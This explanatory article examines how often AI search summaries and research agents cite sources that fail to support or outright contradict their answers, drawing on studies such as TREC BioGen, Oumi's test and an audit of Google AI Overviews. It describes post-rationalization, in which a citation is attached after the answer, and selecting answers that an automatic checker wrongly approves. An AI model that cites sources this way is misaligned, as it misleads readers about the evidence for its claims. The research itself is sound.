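# When a model's cited sources contradict the answer it gives

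## What does it mean for a cited source to contradict an answer?

AI assistants, including chatbots and the summaries at the top of search pages, often cite sources for what they write. A claim is one checkable statement in the answer, and a citation is the marker or link that ties it to a source. A reader who doubts the claim can follow the link and check. Some cited pages contain nothing about the claim, and some contain the opposite claim.

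Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the ordinary search results, contradicted its own source when Google was asked what year the Classical Music Hall of Fame inducted the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The search found the right page, and the Overview linked to it. That page, on the hall of fame's own website, lists Ma among 165 inductees since 1998, but the Overview's answer was that there was no record of his induction. The New York Times described the case in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The article also covers a test by the AI startup Oumi, in which more than half of the accurate Overviews linked to sites that did not completely support them.

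In a messier case from the same article, the Overview was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum and answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, as Jamaica's Daily Gleaner reported a day later. The Overview linked to three pages. A Facebook page had photos that Marley's daughter Cedella had posted of a visit, but no opening date. A travel blog had inexact information about the opening. Wikipedia's page on the museum gave both 1986 and 1987, so it both contradicts and supports the answer, and a checker who stops at the first date will miss the conflict.

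Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about a possible lawsuit over Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when the wrestler had died. The Overview replied, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Beneath it Punwasi saw a Daily Mail article with Hogan's death in the headline. The newspaper account does not specify whether the Overview cited that article or whether it was an ordinary search result further down the page. If it was an ordinary result, the Overview was contradicted by a page displayed below it, not by a source it cited. Nobody can reliably infer from the search results which pages an Overview cited. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains that Overviews cited did not appear in the first-page results for the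 same query.

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes these as links "to web content that supports the information presented in the overview", so it is fair to judge them by whether they provide that support. A source supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. A claim is unsupported if the cited source does neither, and contradicted if the source contains something incompatible with it, so every contradicted claim is also unsupported.

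### How an answer comes by its citations

A model can produce a cited answer in three basic ways, which differ in what its context contains when it writes.

The first is to cite while writing. The system runs a search based on the user's question and puts passages that look relevant in the model's input, usually numbered. The model then writes its answer, adding the numbers as it goes. Answering with retrieved documents in the input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text that cites its evidence and found that retrieving first was the most common design, used in 58% of the approaches that draw on outside sources. They also point out that standard RAG does not produce references by itself. Developers have to add a mechanism, often just an instruction in the prompt. The "[3]"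 after a sentence is then generated text like the sentence itself, and nothing in the design guarantees that the sentence came from passage 3.

The second way is for the model to draft the answer without citations, then attach sources to its claims in a second pass. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, treat this as a separate paradigm from citing while writing, because it separates the choice of sources entirely from text generation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a hybrid in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, in which the model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer without citation markers, and a new search then finds sources to attach. The cited page may therefore be one that the model never read.

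The third way is to name sources from memory. An unaided assistant, one that answers without searching and without documents in its input, has only its parametric memory, which is what training stored in the model's internal numbers. It can still write out an author, a title and a web address, generating them the same way as the rest of its text. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors this way.

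Commercial products do not always fit neatly into one of these. Google published an account of its method in November 2026, which Schwartz (2026) quotes in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The system starts from the ranked search results and gives the model snippets from those pages. The model may then run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, which sets off searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds. The model then composes a response from the results, "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". That wording could describe either a model that cites as it writes or a separate step that matches sources to the text afterward. Deep research agents run many searches, often through several cooperating models, and write long cited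 reports. This adds more stages at which a claim can diverge from its source.

### Five outcomes for one claim

Suppose an assistant writes that the footbridge in the invented town of Tarnwick opened in May 1932, and cites a source for it. Five things may be true of that citation.

| Outcome | What stands behind the citation | Can a reader find out by checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | A page that dates the opening to May 1934 | Yes |
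| Silent | A page about repainting the bridge, with no opening date | Yes, by reading all of it |
| Partly supported | A page that gives the year 1932 and no month | Yes, with some care |
| Nonexistent source | A history of Tarnwick that nobody wrote | Usually, by searching for it |
| Supported but unused | A page that gives May 1932, which played no part in the answer | No |

A source contradicts an answer only if the two cannot both be true. A page that gives March 1932 as the end of construction does not contradict a May opening. Neither does a 1931 newspaper that gives 1933 as the planned date, since plans change. The Ma case clearly meets this test, because a public list with his name on it is a record of his induction.

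A source that doesn't address a claim is different from one that contradicts it, although many counts put both under "unsupported" (some, including Xu and colleagues', separate them). The first gives a reader no evidence either way, while the second gives a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. Citations to sources that don't address the claim are also much older than chatbots. *How Are Citations Wrong?*, a 2026 taxonomy of citation errors in scientific papers, calls this category "No Evidence" and illustrates it with a published sentence on organic materials in electronic devices that cites five references. The citations were so far off topic that the researchers whose work was cited later published an article about them.

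People who check citations are most likely to disagree about partial support. The Tarnwick claim contains two claims, that the bridge opened in 1932 and that it opened in May. If a checker judges them separately, one is supported and the other is not, but if the checker judges them together, the whole claim is strictly speaking unsupported, because the page does not establish what the assistant wrote. This choice can change a study's headline figure a good deal. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Oumi's test counted an Overview as "fully supported" only if the cited sources backed every claim in it, including extra facts that nobody had asked for, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail an otherwise well-sourced answer.

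The crudest failure is to cite a source that doesn't exist. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, describes a machine-written report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title looks like that of a real regulation, but the benchmark's checks could not match it to any valid statute, judicial interpretation or regulation. The benchmark treats this separately from misreading a real law, which is sensible because one error can be far more common than the other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal norms by 15 models. The norm was real but did not support the claim in 45.2% of the citations, and it did not exist in 1.6%, so checking only that each norm existed would have caught about one in thirty of these bad citations.

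In the last outcome, the source supports the claim, but the model may have produced "May 1932" from parametric memory and would have written it whatever the page contained. A reader who follows the link can't detect this. Reaching an answer without regard to the source and then attaching a source that seems to fit is called post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the capital of Germany. The model has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then picked a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. The reader gets a hint of post-rationalization only if the model also cites the nightlife document, which mentions Berlin but says nothing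 about capitals.

Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim. Citation faithfulness means that the source also helped cause the model to make the claim, a condition that takes some work to define formally and more to test. The first four outcomes in the table are whole or partial failures of correctness, and so also of faithfulness, because a faithful citation has to be correct. The fifth is a failure of faithfulness only.

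A citation can be both correct and faithful even when the answer is false. This would happen if the page on the Tarnwick bridge had the wrong date and the model copied it accurately. Something similar may have happened with the Marley museum, since Wikipedia did give 1987 as one of its two dates. An answer can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. The bridge may have opened in May 1932 even though the cited page is only about paint.

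### What a mismatch tells us about how the answer arose

When a page contradicts the answer that cites it, sometimes the model will not have used the page and the link will be only decorative. That is the natural conclusion, but the central question about these failures is whether it holds in general, and what a mismatch reveals about how a system produced its answer. The Ma case shows why this question is hard.

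Google says the model receives snippets, which need not include everything on a page. A snippet from a list of 165 names could easily leave Ma out, and the model may have wrongly concluded from it that there was no record of an induction. In that case the full page contradicts the answer, but the part the model read doesn't mention Ma. Alternatively, the snippet may have included Ma's name and the model misread it or gave it too little weight. A third possibility is that the denial came from parametric memory, and the hall of fame's site was linked because it was obviously the relevant place to send someone. The answer and link would look the same in all three cases, even though the page shaped the answer in the first and had no part in it in the third.

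When a cited source contradicts an answer, the model cannot have reached its claim by accurately reading the contradicting line. Agreement is less informative, because a page can agree with the answer whether the model read it carefully or not at all. But a contradiction doesn't show whether the model misread the line, overrode it or never received it, and these faults have different remedies. Better snippets would help if the model never received the line, but not if it overrode it.

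Outsiders can compare an answer with the visible cited page to establish that the two conflict, but they usually cannot tell why from that comparison alone. Nobody outside Google can know for certain what text went into the model, which Webb calls the biggest methodological challenge in Oumi's test. Oumi assumed that the text consisted of each cited page's title and address and the fragment that the link pointed to, but the model may also have had other passages from those pages, or sources that the Overview never showed. To find out why an answer conflicts with its source, a researcher has to control what the model reads, change it, and see whether the answer changes too.

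## How do researchers check whether a source supports an answer?

In most checks, a person or program splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, fetches the sources and judges whether each source supports its claim. People are slow. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) hired 34 people to check four search assistants, and each answer with citations took them about four minutes. Programs can check thousands of answers, but they often disagree with people.

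Every step involves choices that affect the result. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim. This is simple but crude, because a sentence such as "cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims and may have a separate citation for each. They also required a source for every statement about the outside world, however obvious or hard to verify. Their instructions give "In February 2023, LeBron James took 261,960 total breaths" as an example of a sentence that needs one. In *BioACE*, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) tested a finer method, in which a language model breaks both the answer and the source into "nuggets" of one fact each and then compares the two lists.

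Matching a claim to its citation is ambiguous when a citation marker follows two sentences, because the marker may cover both or only the second. Fetching the source fails when the link is dead or leads to a paywall. The last step, judging whether the source supports the claim, needs a test that different checkers can apply in the same way.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which many later studies use. The checker puts "According to this source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence. For example, "According to the hall of fame's website, there is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction" clearly fails.

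A sentence *s*, read at a given time, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters because the truth of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is read. The sentence also has to make sense on its own. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the assistant answers "he was 25 years old", the checker first expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded version an explicature. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports it, even though the passage never mentions his age.

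Checkers must judge how much inference to allow. In one hard case that researchers describe, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the checker has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim is about the theatrical versions.

In one set of studies, annotators first read the answer without the source and said whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and said whether it supported all of the information in the answer. Hiding the source at first stopped them from using it to fill gaps in the answer. Five people judged each example, and they answered "no" even if only a small detail was altered. The published scores cover only the answers that passed the first stage, which can make a weak model look better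 than it is. Annotators understood just 43% of one small model's answers and found that the source fully supported 82.6% of those, or only about 36% of all its answers.

AIS doesn't check whether the source itself is true. It also gives only a yes or no, so a page that doesn't address the claim and a page that refutes it both get a "no".

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of judgment into two scores that a program can compute. Its benchmark, ALCE, splits a collection of documents into 100-word passages and lets a model cite up to three for each sentence. ALCE then checks the citations with a natural language inference (NLI) model. NLI usually means classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, but ALCE's NLI model, TRUE, outputs only 1 for "entails"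 and 0 for anything else.

Write φ(*x*, *s*) for the judge's verdict on passage *x* and sentence *s*. The two scores are then:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that do some work. A citation *c* scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and *c* is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the sentence's other passages, *s*) = 1, meaning that *c* fails to support the sentence alone and the sentence doesn't need it.

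Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the Tarnwick footbridge, with five citations.

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | A: it opened in May 1932. B: it opened in May 1934. | 1 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| It is 60 metres long and made of steel. | C: the length. D: the material. | 1 | C = 1, D = 1 |
| Ada Holm designed it. | E: a repainting job, with no designer named. | 0 | E = 0 |

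Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. C and D both count toward precision because neither supports the whole second sentence on its own, and removing either would leave the sentence without full support.

Passage B contradicts the first sentence, but the scores don't show this. The judge receives A and B as one text and returns 1 because of the line about May 1932, so the sentence passes. B then counts as irrelevant, just as a passage about paint would. The judge might instead return 0 because of the conflict. The first sentence would then fail, and so would the citation to A, because precision depends on recall. The scores would drop to 33% and 40%, but the citations to A and B would be penalized equally, even though only B contradicts the sentence.

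The scores would also stay the same if E contradicted the third sentence by naming a different designer instead of being silent about it. An answer with two contradicting citations (B and E) can therefore get the same 67% recall and 60% precision as an answer with two silent ones. Deleting the citation to E would raise precision to 75% but leave recall at 67%, so low recall may mean that citations are bad or missing.

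A passage that supports only part of a claim can also be counted as irrelevant. If passage C gave both the length and the material, D would count as irrelevant even though it supports "made of steel". *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring smaller claims, found a case like this in ALCE's output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm overlooks partial support.

In one 2023 study, even the best models' answers lacked complete support from their citations about half the time on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. On a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it cited passages as it wrote, and 26.7% when it answered from memory and a separate search then attached a passage to each sentence.

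### Counting contradictions separately

Liu and colleagues had human annotators mark each citation as giving full, partial or no support, which is more detailed than a 1 or a 0. In early 2023, they sent 1,450 queries to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Recall, the share of sentences that were fully supported, ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. YouChat's recall was low largely because it often gave no citations. When it did give one, the page supported the sentence 63.6% of the time.

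These categories still don't isolate contradictions. "Partial support" includes pages that contradict part of a sentence, and "no support" includes both irrelevant pages and pages that refute the sentence. Annotators could also choose "Citation Has Support but also Refutes Statement" or report that two citations contradicted each other, but both options are only for mixed evidence.

The biomedical track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, does score contradictions separately. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems answered 30 health questions from the public. Each answer had at most 250 words, and each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from PubMed, the database of medical research. Experts then labelled the citations, and the Citation Contradict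 Rate is the share of all citations that were labelled as contradicting. For the Tarnwick answer, the rate would be 1/5, or 20%, rising to 40% if E named a different designer.

The experts' results cover 17 sets of answers, which TREC calls runs. Averaged over these runs, 63% of citations supported their sentence and 3.3% contradicted it. The remaining third or so did neither, making them about ten times as common as contradicting citations. Researchers can't estimate a run's support rate from its contradiction rate, or the reverse. In the run with the highest support rate, 92.4%, experts found that 3.5% of citations contradicted the answer. The lowest contradiction rate, 1.1%, came from a run in which only 29.4% of citations supported the answer.

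### How reliable are the automatic checkers?

The TREC organisers also had a language model, Llama-3.3, grade the answers. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Llama graded the same 17 runs too leniently, finding that 89% of citations supported their sentence and 1.2% contradicted it, compared with the experts' 63% and 3.3%. In the run where the experts found the most contradictions, 6.5%, Llama found 0.5%.

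Relying on a model to judge citations can mislead a team about its own system. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) report that a Llama judge gave their entry a contradict rate of zero, and they conclude that none of its citations contradicts its claim. Llama had also given an earlier run by the same team a contradict rate of zero, but experts who graded that run put the rate at 1.3%. The experts put the earlier run's support rate at 52%, compared with Llama's 94%.

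In the *BioACE* tests, Gupta and colleagues compared several checkers' labels with experts' labels on answers to 40 medical questions. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the checker is right when it assigns a label) with recall (what share of the true cases it finds). A perfect checker scores 100. When the only labels were "attributable" and "not attributable", Llama-3.3 did best, scoring 77 before extra training and 78 after it. TRUE, the judge in ALCE, scored 66. Two versions of AttrScore, a checker built for judging citations, scored 62 and 75. Rankings of the competing systems based on the checkers' labels correlated only weakly with the experts' rankings.

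ALCE did better in its own validation, where Gao and colleagues compared it with human judgments and found an accuracy of 85.1% for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. Its average scores were even closer to the human ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. For ChatGPT on factual questions, average recall was 74.7% when measured by people and 75.3% when measured by ALCE. An average can be about right even when about one recall verdict in seven is wrong, so ALCE is good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether a particular source contradicts a particular claim.

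Automatic scores agree less with human judgments when a system optimises for the checker. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall score from ALCE's automatic checker. This score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. Some of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the checker wrongly approved.

Most checkers have difficulty with partial support. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven checkers on 12,681 sentence–citation pairs that Liu and colleagues' annotators had labelled. The best could separate full support from no support fairly well, but struggled to tell partial support from either. In one example, an assistant says that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the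 Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited page supports only the first claim, and three checkers gave the pair inconsistent scores.

Newer models do much better, at least on an easier test. *How Are Citations Wrong?*, published in November 2026, contains 1,453 citations in the style of scientific papers, each with the passage that should support it. Researchers made many of the incorrect citations by altering correct ones, for example by changing a 30% rate of side effects to 50%. They sorted the errors into nine types. Some clearly contradict the passage, such as a wrong number or a reversed finding, while others are overgeneralisations or claims with partial or no support. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to label each citation as correct or as one of the nine error types.

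With reasoning switched on, the models had F1 scores of only 47 to 60 across the ten categories, with each category weighted equally. When the researchers counted every error type as "incorrect", the same verdicts scored 92 to 97, so the models could usually detect an error but not identify its type. They were best at recognising passages with no evidence for the claim (92 to 99) and very poor at recognising partial support (19 to 43), though the set has only 25 examples of partial support. Wrong names were also difficult. The models' written reasoning shows that they tended to correct the name silently before judging the citation, which could lead a checker to approve a claim that the source contradicts.

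The 92 to 97 figures come from newer models than Llama-3.3 but also from an easier task, so they don't measure how accurately a modern checker would judge real AI answers. The models received the relevant passage and didn't have to find it in a long page, and researchers had planted many of the errors. The *BioACE* answers came from real systems, whose mistakes may be subtler.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. In Liu and colleagues' study, two annotators judging the same citation agreed on its level of support 82% of the time. If a program disagrees with one annotator in 15% of cases, some of those may therefore be errors and others may be cases where human annotators would also disagree. Disagreement among annotators can't explain the TREC results, however, because when Llama disagreed with the experts, it usually rated the support higher than they did.

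Finding contradicting sources is even harder. In another TREC task, systems had to search PubMed for abstracts that supported a given answer sentence and abstracts that contradicted it. In the expert evaluation, the best precision was 68% for supporting abstracts, counting partial support, and 8% for contradicting ones. Some sentences may have had no contradicting abstract to find, which would lower the 8% figure, but Gupta and colleagues conclude that systems struggle to identify contradicting citations.

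### How much of the source should the checker read?

The same page can get different verdicts depending on how much of it the checker reads. For example, a model might claim that a footbridge in Tarnwick opened in May 1932 and cite a 2,000-word history of Tarnwick. The history opens with a headline from 1931, "New footbridge to open May 1932", then discusses paint, and mentions in its last paragraph that a strike delayed the opening until May 1934. A hasty checker could accept a snippet from the top as support for the claim. A snippet from the middle doesn't mention when the bridge opened, and the full page contradicts the claim.

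Researchers often make this choice unintentionally, when a checker truncates the source. Most of the checkers that Zhang and colleagues tested accept at most 512 words, while many of the cited web pages have thousands. A checker that cuts off the Tarnwick page at 512 words never reaches the part about the strike. Joining passages, as ALCE does, can cause the same problem, and *ALiiCE* describes a case in which the joined text was too long for the NLI model.

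Zhang and colleagues avoided the limit by cutting pages into chunks of up to 150 words and judging each chunk. Smaller pieces may also make contradictions easier to detect. In a preliminary test, Sahoo and colleagues found that a small NLI model was 4.8 times as good at detecting contradictions when given a document sentence by sentence as when given the whole document at once. The difference can be tiny when checking for support. In the *BioACE* tests, Llama's F1 score was 76.6 with the whole abstract and 77.1 with only the sentence most similar to the claim.

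A checker that splits a page into pieces needs a rule for combining the verdicts on them. One of the methods in *BioACE* accepts a document if any three-sentence piece supports the claim. Another labels the source and answer "contradicts" if a single fact in the source conflicts with the answer, even if other facts support it. Wikipedia's page on the Bob Marley museum gives two opening years, so it would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

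How much text researchers need to check depends on what they want to know. To find out whether a citation supports the answer, they should check the full page, because that is what a reader who follows the link will see. The TREC experts judged abstracts, and the full articles might sometimes have changed their verdict. To find out whether a model misread its source, researchers need the exact text that was in the model's input.

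## How often do search assistants cite sources that fail to support or contradict them?

In the spring of 2026, about one in 25 claims in Google's AI Overviews conflicted with a page the Overview cited. For another one in 14, the cited text that researchers could collect didn't address the claim. These rates come from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April. Google produced an Overview for 7,583 of the queries, which gave the researchers 98,020 claims to compare with the cited pages. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, extracted the claims and assigned one of five labels to each.

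| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same information | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. | The date and time of the ceremony, its usual length and the previous year's ending time | 4.4% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |
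| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director, is from 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |

"Incorrect" and "ambiguous" claims both conflict with a cited page, and together they make up 4.1%. Grok compared claims only with the cited pages, so some "incorrect" claims may be true.

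An Overview has 13 claims on average, so 4.1% is roughly one contradicted claim for every two Overviews. But the failures are concentrated in some Overviews. The cited pages supported every claim in 42% of the Overviews that the researchers could check, and fewer than half of the claims in just under 3%.

In the TREC test, citations that didn't address the claim were about ten times as common as ones that contradicted it, but in the Overviews, omitted claims were less than twice as common as contradicted ones. The method probably explains part of this difference. Overviews cite a median of eight pages, and Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all of them. They counted a claim as omitted only if none of the pages addressed it, but as "incorrect" or "ambiguous" if even one page conflicted with it.

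### How far can these figures be trusted?

Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts of "omitted", "incorrect" or "ambiguous". This is encouraging, but 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. If one in 20 of a checker's verdicts were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about a third of the time. The two people also worked from the pages that Grok had matched to each claim, so they could easily have missed a supporting page that Grok had overlooked.

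Missing pages are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, although YouTube was the site that Overviews cited most. Some claims counted as "omitted" may have been supported there. If every omitted or incorrect claim in an Overview that cited such a site was supported by that site, the combined failure rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, and missing pages explain the contradictions less well, because a claim supported by a Facebook post can still be contradicted by a news article.

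Some of the apparent contradictions arose because the cited page changed before the researchers checked it. For a query such as "weather today", an Overview takes temperatures from Google's live weather data and cites a weather page. By the time the researchers' program fetched the page, often hours or days later, the numbers had changed, so Grok marked accurate claims as incorrect or omitted. In the Climate category, which is mostly weather, the pages supported only 48% of claims. This category had just 128 Overviews, so it can't explain much of the overall rate, but similar problems affected queries about school closings and products in stock. For this reason, Xu and colleagues treat their failure rate as an upper bound.

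Citing more credible sites doesn't seem to make an assistant's claims much better supported, since it can misreport a reliable page as easily as an unreliable one. The researchers scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while those in the ordinary first-page results averaged 0.61. But the researchers found that source quality and support for claims were largely independent. For example, Overviews about sports cited more credible sites than those about entertainment (0.75 and 0.70), yet support for claims was close to the overall average in both.

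The figures cover trending searches from a US location, about half of them on sports. When the same query produced an Overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, so a reader who repeats a search may get a different answer with different faults.

### Claims or whole answers?

The failure rate is much higher when counted per answer than per claim. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims failed, but 58% of Overviews had at least one failed claim. If failures were spread randomly across claims, an Overview with 13 claims would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The actual figure is lower because failed claims tend to cluster in the same Overviews.

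Oumi's finding that more than half of accurate Overviews lacked complete support is also a percentage of whole answers. According to Webb, who described the test for the company, Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model was behind the Overviews, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. It could check citations for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews. Of these, 91% were correct, with 39% correct and fully supported and 52% correct but with at least one unsupported claim, so 57% of the correct answers lacked full support.

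This is very close to the 58% in Xu and colleagues' data, but mostly by coincidence. Oumi's Overviews had about three claims each instead of 13, and 33% of those claims were unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. One likely reason for the higher rate is that Oumi's checker read only the fragment that each link pointed to, while Grok read whole pages. A claim failed Oumi's check if its support was one paragraph further down. Oumi's questions were also harder, because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, while trending searches are about things that many websites have just covered.

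The New York Times slightly misreported how the rate changed. According to the article in the Miami Herald, 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February. In Webb's post, these percentages are shares of all answers, right or wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. Since 89% of the answers were correct in October and 94% in February, the share of correct answers without full support was about 42% (37/89) in October and about 60% (56/94) in February. Both figures are a little higher than the Times reported, but the rise is nearly the same.

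With about 150 correct answers in each round, each share has a margin of error of around eight points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point rise. Webb suggests that models that reason before answering may make up more, but Overviews that include more facts would also fail more often, even if the error rate per claim stayed the same. The rise therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 misreports sources more often.

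Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because some of SimpleQA's answers are wrong and its questions are unlike real searches. Wrong answers in SimpleQA could distort Oumi's accuracy figures, but they don't affect whether a cited page supports a claim. The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger, given how much lower the failure rate was for trending searches. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a cleaned-up version that Google prefers. Those scores measure accuracy, so they don't answer the objection as it applies to citations.

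Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It offers a platform for building AI models, including checkers like HallOumi++, which judged support in this test, and Webb's post promotes the platform with free credits. A high rate of unsupported claims makes such checkers look more necessary. But the Times asked for the study, and Webb acknowledges not knowing what text Gemini received. Oumi manually checked HallOumi++ on only 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. HallOumi++ can also label a claim a "lie", but the published results only divide claims into supported and unsupported, so they don't show how often sources contradicted claims.

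### Health questions

An independent team later used Oumi's public checker, HallOumi, on health questions and found an even higher failure rate. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between 16 and 18 September 2026. HallOumi rated 47.1% of the 12,175 statements with readable citations as supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

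HallOumi turned out to be too strict. Two people labelled 100 of the statements themselves and disagreed with HallOumi on 19. In 16 of those 19, they saw support where HallOumi saw none. HallOumi recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that they considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers used these numbers to estimate what the support rate would be without HallOumi's errors:

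corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

After correction, the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements and failed to support the other 43%. The 95% confidence interval for the supported share is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 labels. HallOumi doesn't label contradictions separately, so the 43% includes both statements that the cited pages contradict and statements that they don't address.

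Health had the best result of any topic in Xu and colleagues' audit, with 94.8% of claims supported. That figure comes from only 74 Overviews, but the gap between it and Agnoli and colleagues' result is too large to be explained by the small sample. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to that statement, so a claim would fail if the page supporting it was cited elsewhere in the answer. The questions also differed. Half of those from HealthBench were longer than 31 words, and many included details of a person's situation. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the uncorrected support rate was still only 49.9% for single questions of up to 44 words.

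The support rate leaves out statements without a citation. A further 20.8% of all statements in these Overviews were factual claims with no source. Overviews cited nothing at all more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

Overviews with a larger share of supported statements were not more accurate or complete. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the scores had practically no correlation with the share of supported statements (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1). Overviews without any sources scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with sources. One possible reason is that Gemini answers largely from what it learned in training and uses the cited pages little. Another is that the cited pages are out of date or depart from medical consensus, so following them faithfully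 doesn't help. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. HallOumi's errors would also have weakened any real correlation.

### Long research reports

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. They gave each citation three scores: "Link Works" for whether the page opens, "Relevant Content" for whether it is on the same topic as the claim, and "Fact Check" for whether it supports the claim's facts. With GPT-5.4, one link failed in 2,159 checks and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the citations passed the fact check.

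The models date from late 2024 to early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best fact-check score, 76.8%, and the open-weight model OSS-120B had the worst, 24.4%. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 (58.8%). In a separate experiment, scores fell as agents ran more searches.

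These scores don't show how often the sources contradicted the reports, because a citation failed the fact check whether the page contradicted the claim, lacked the facts or left the judge uncertain. Some claims may also have failed unfairly. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own, even if the agent had meant it only for the last sentence.

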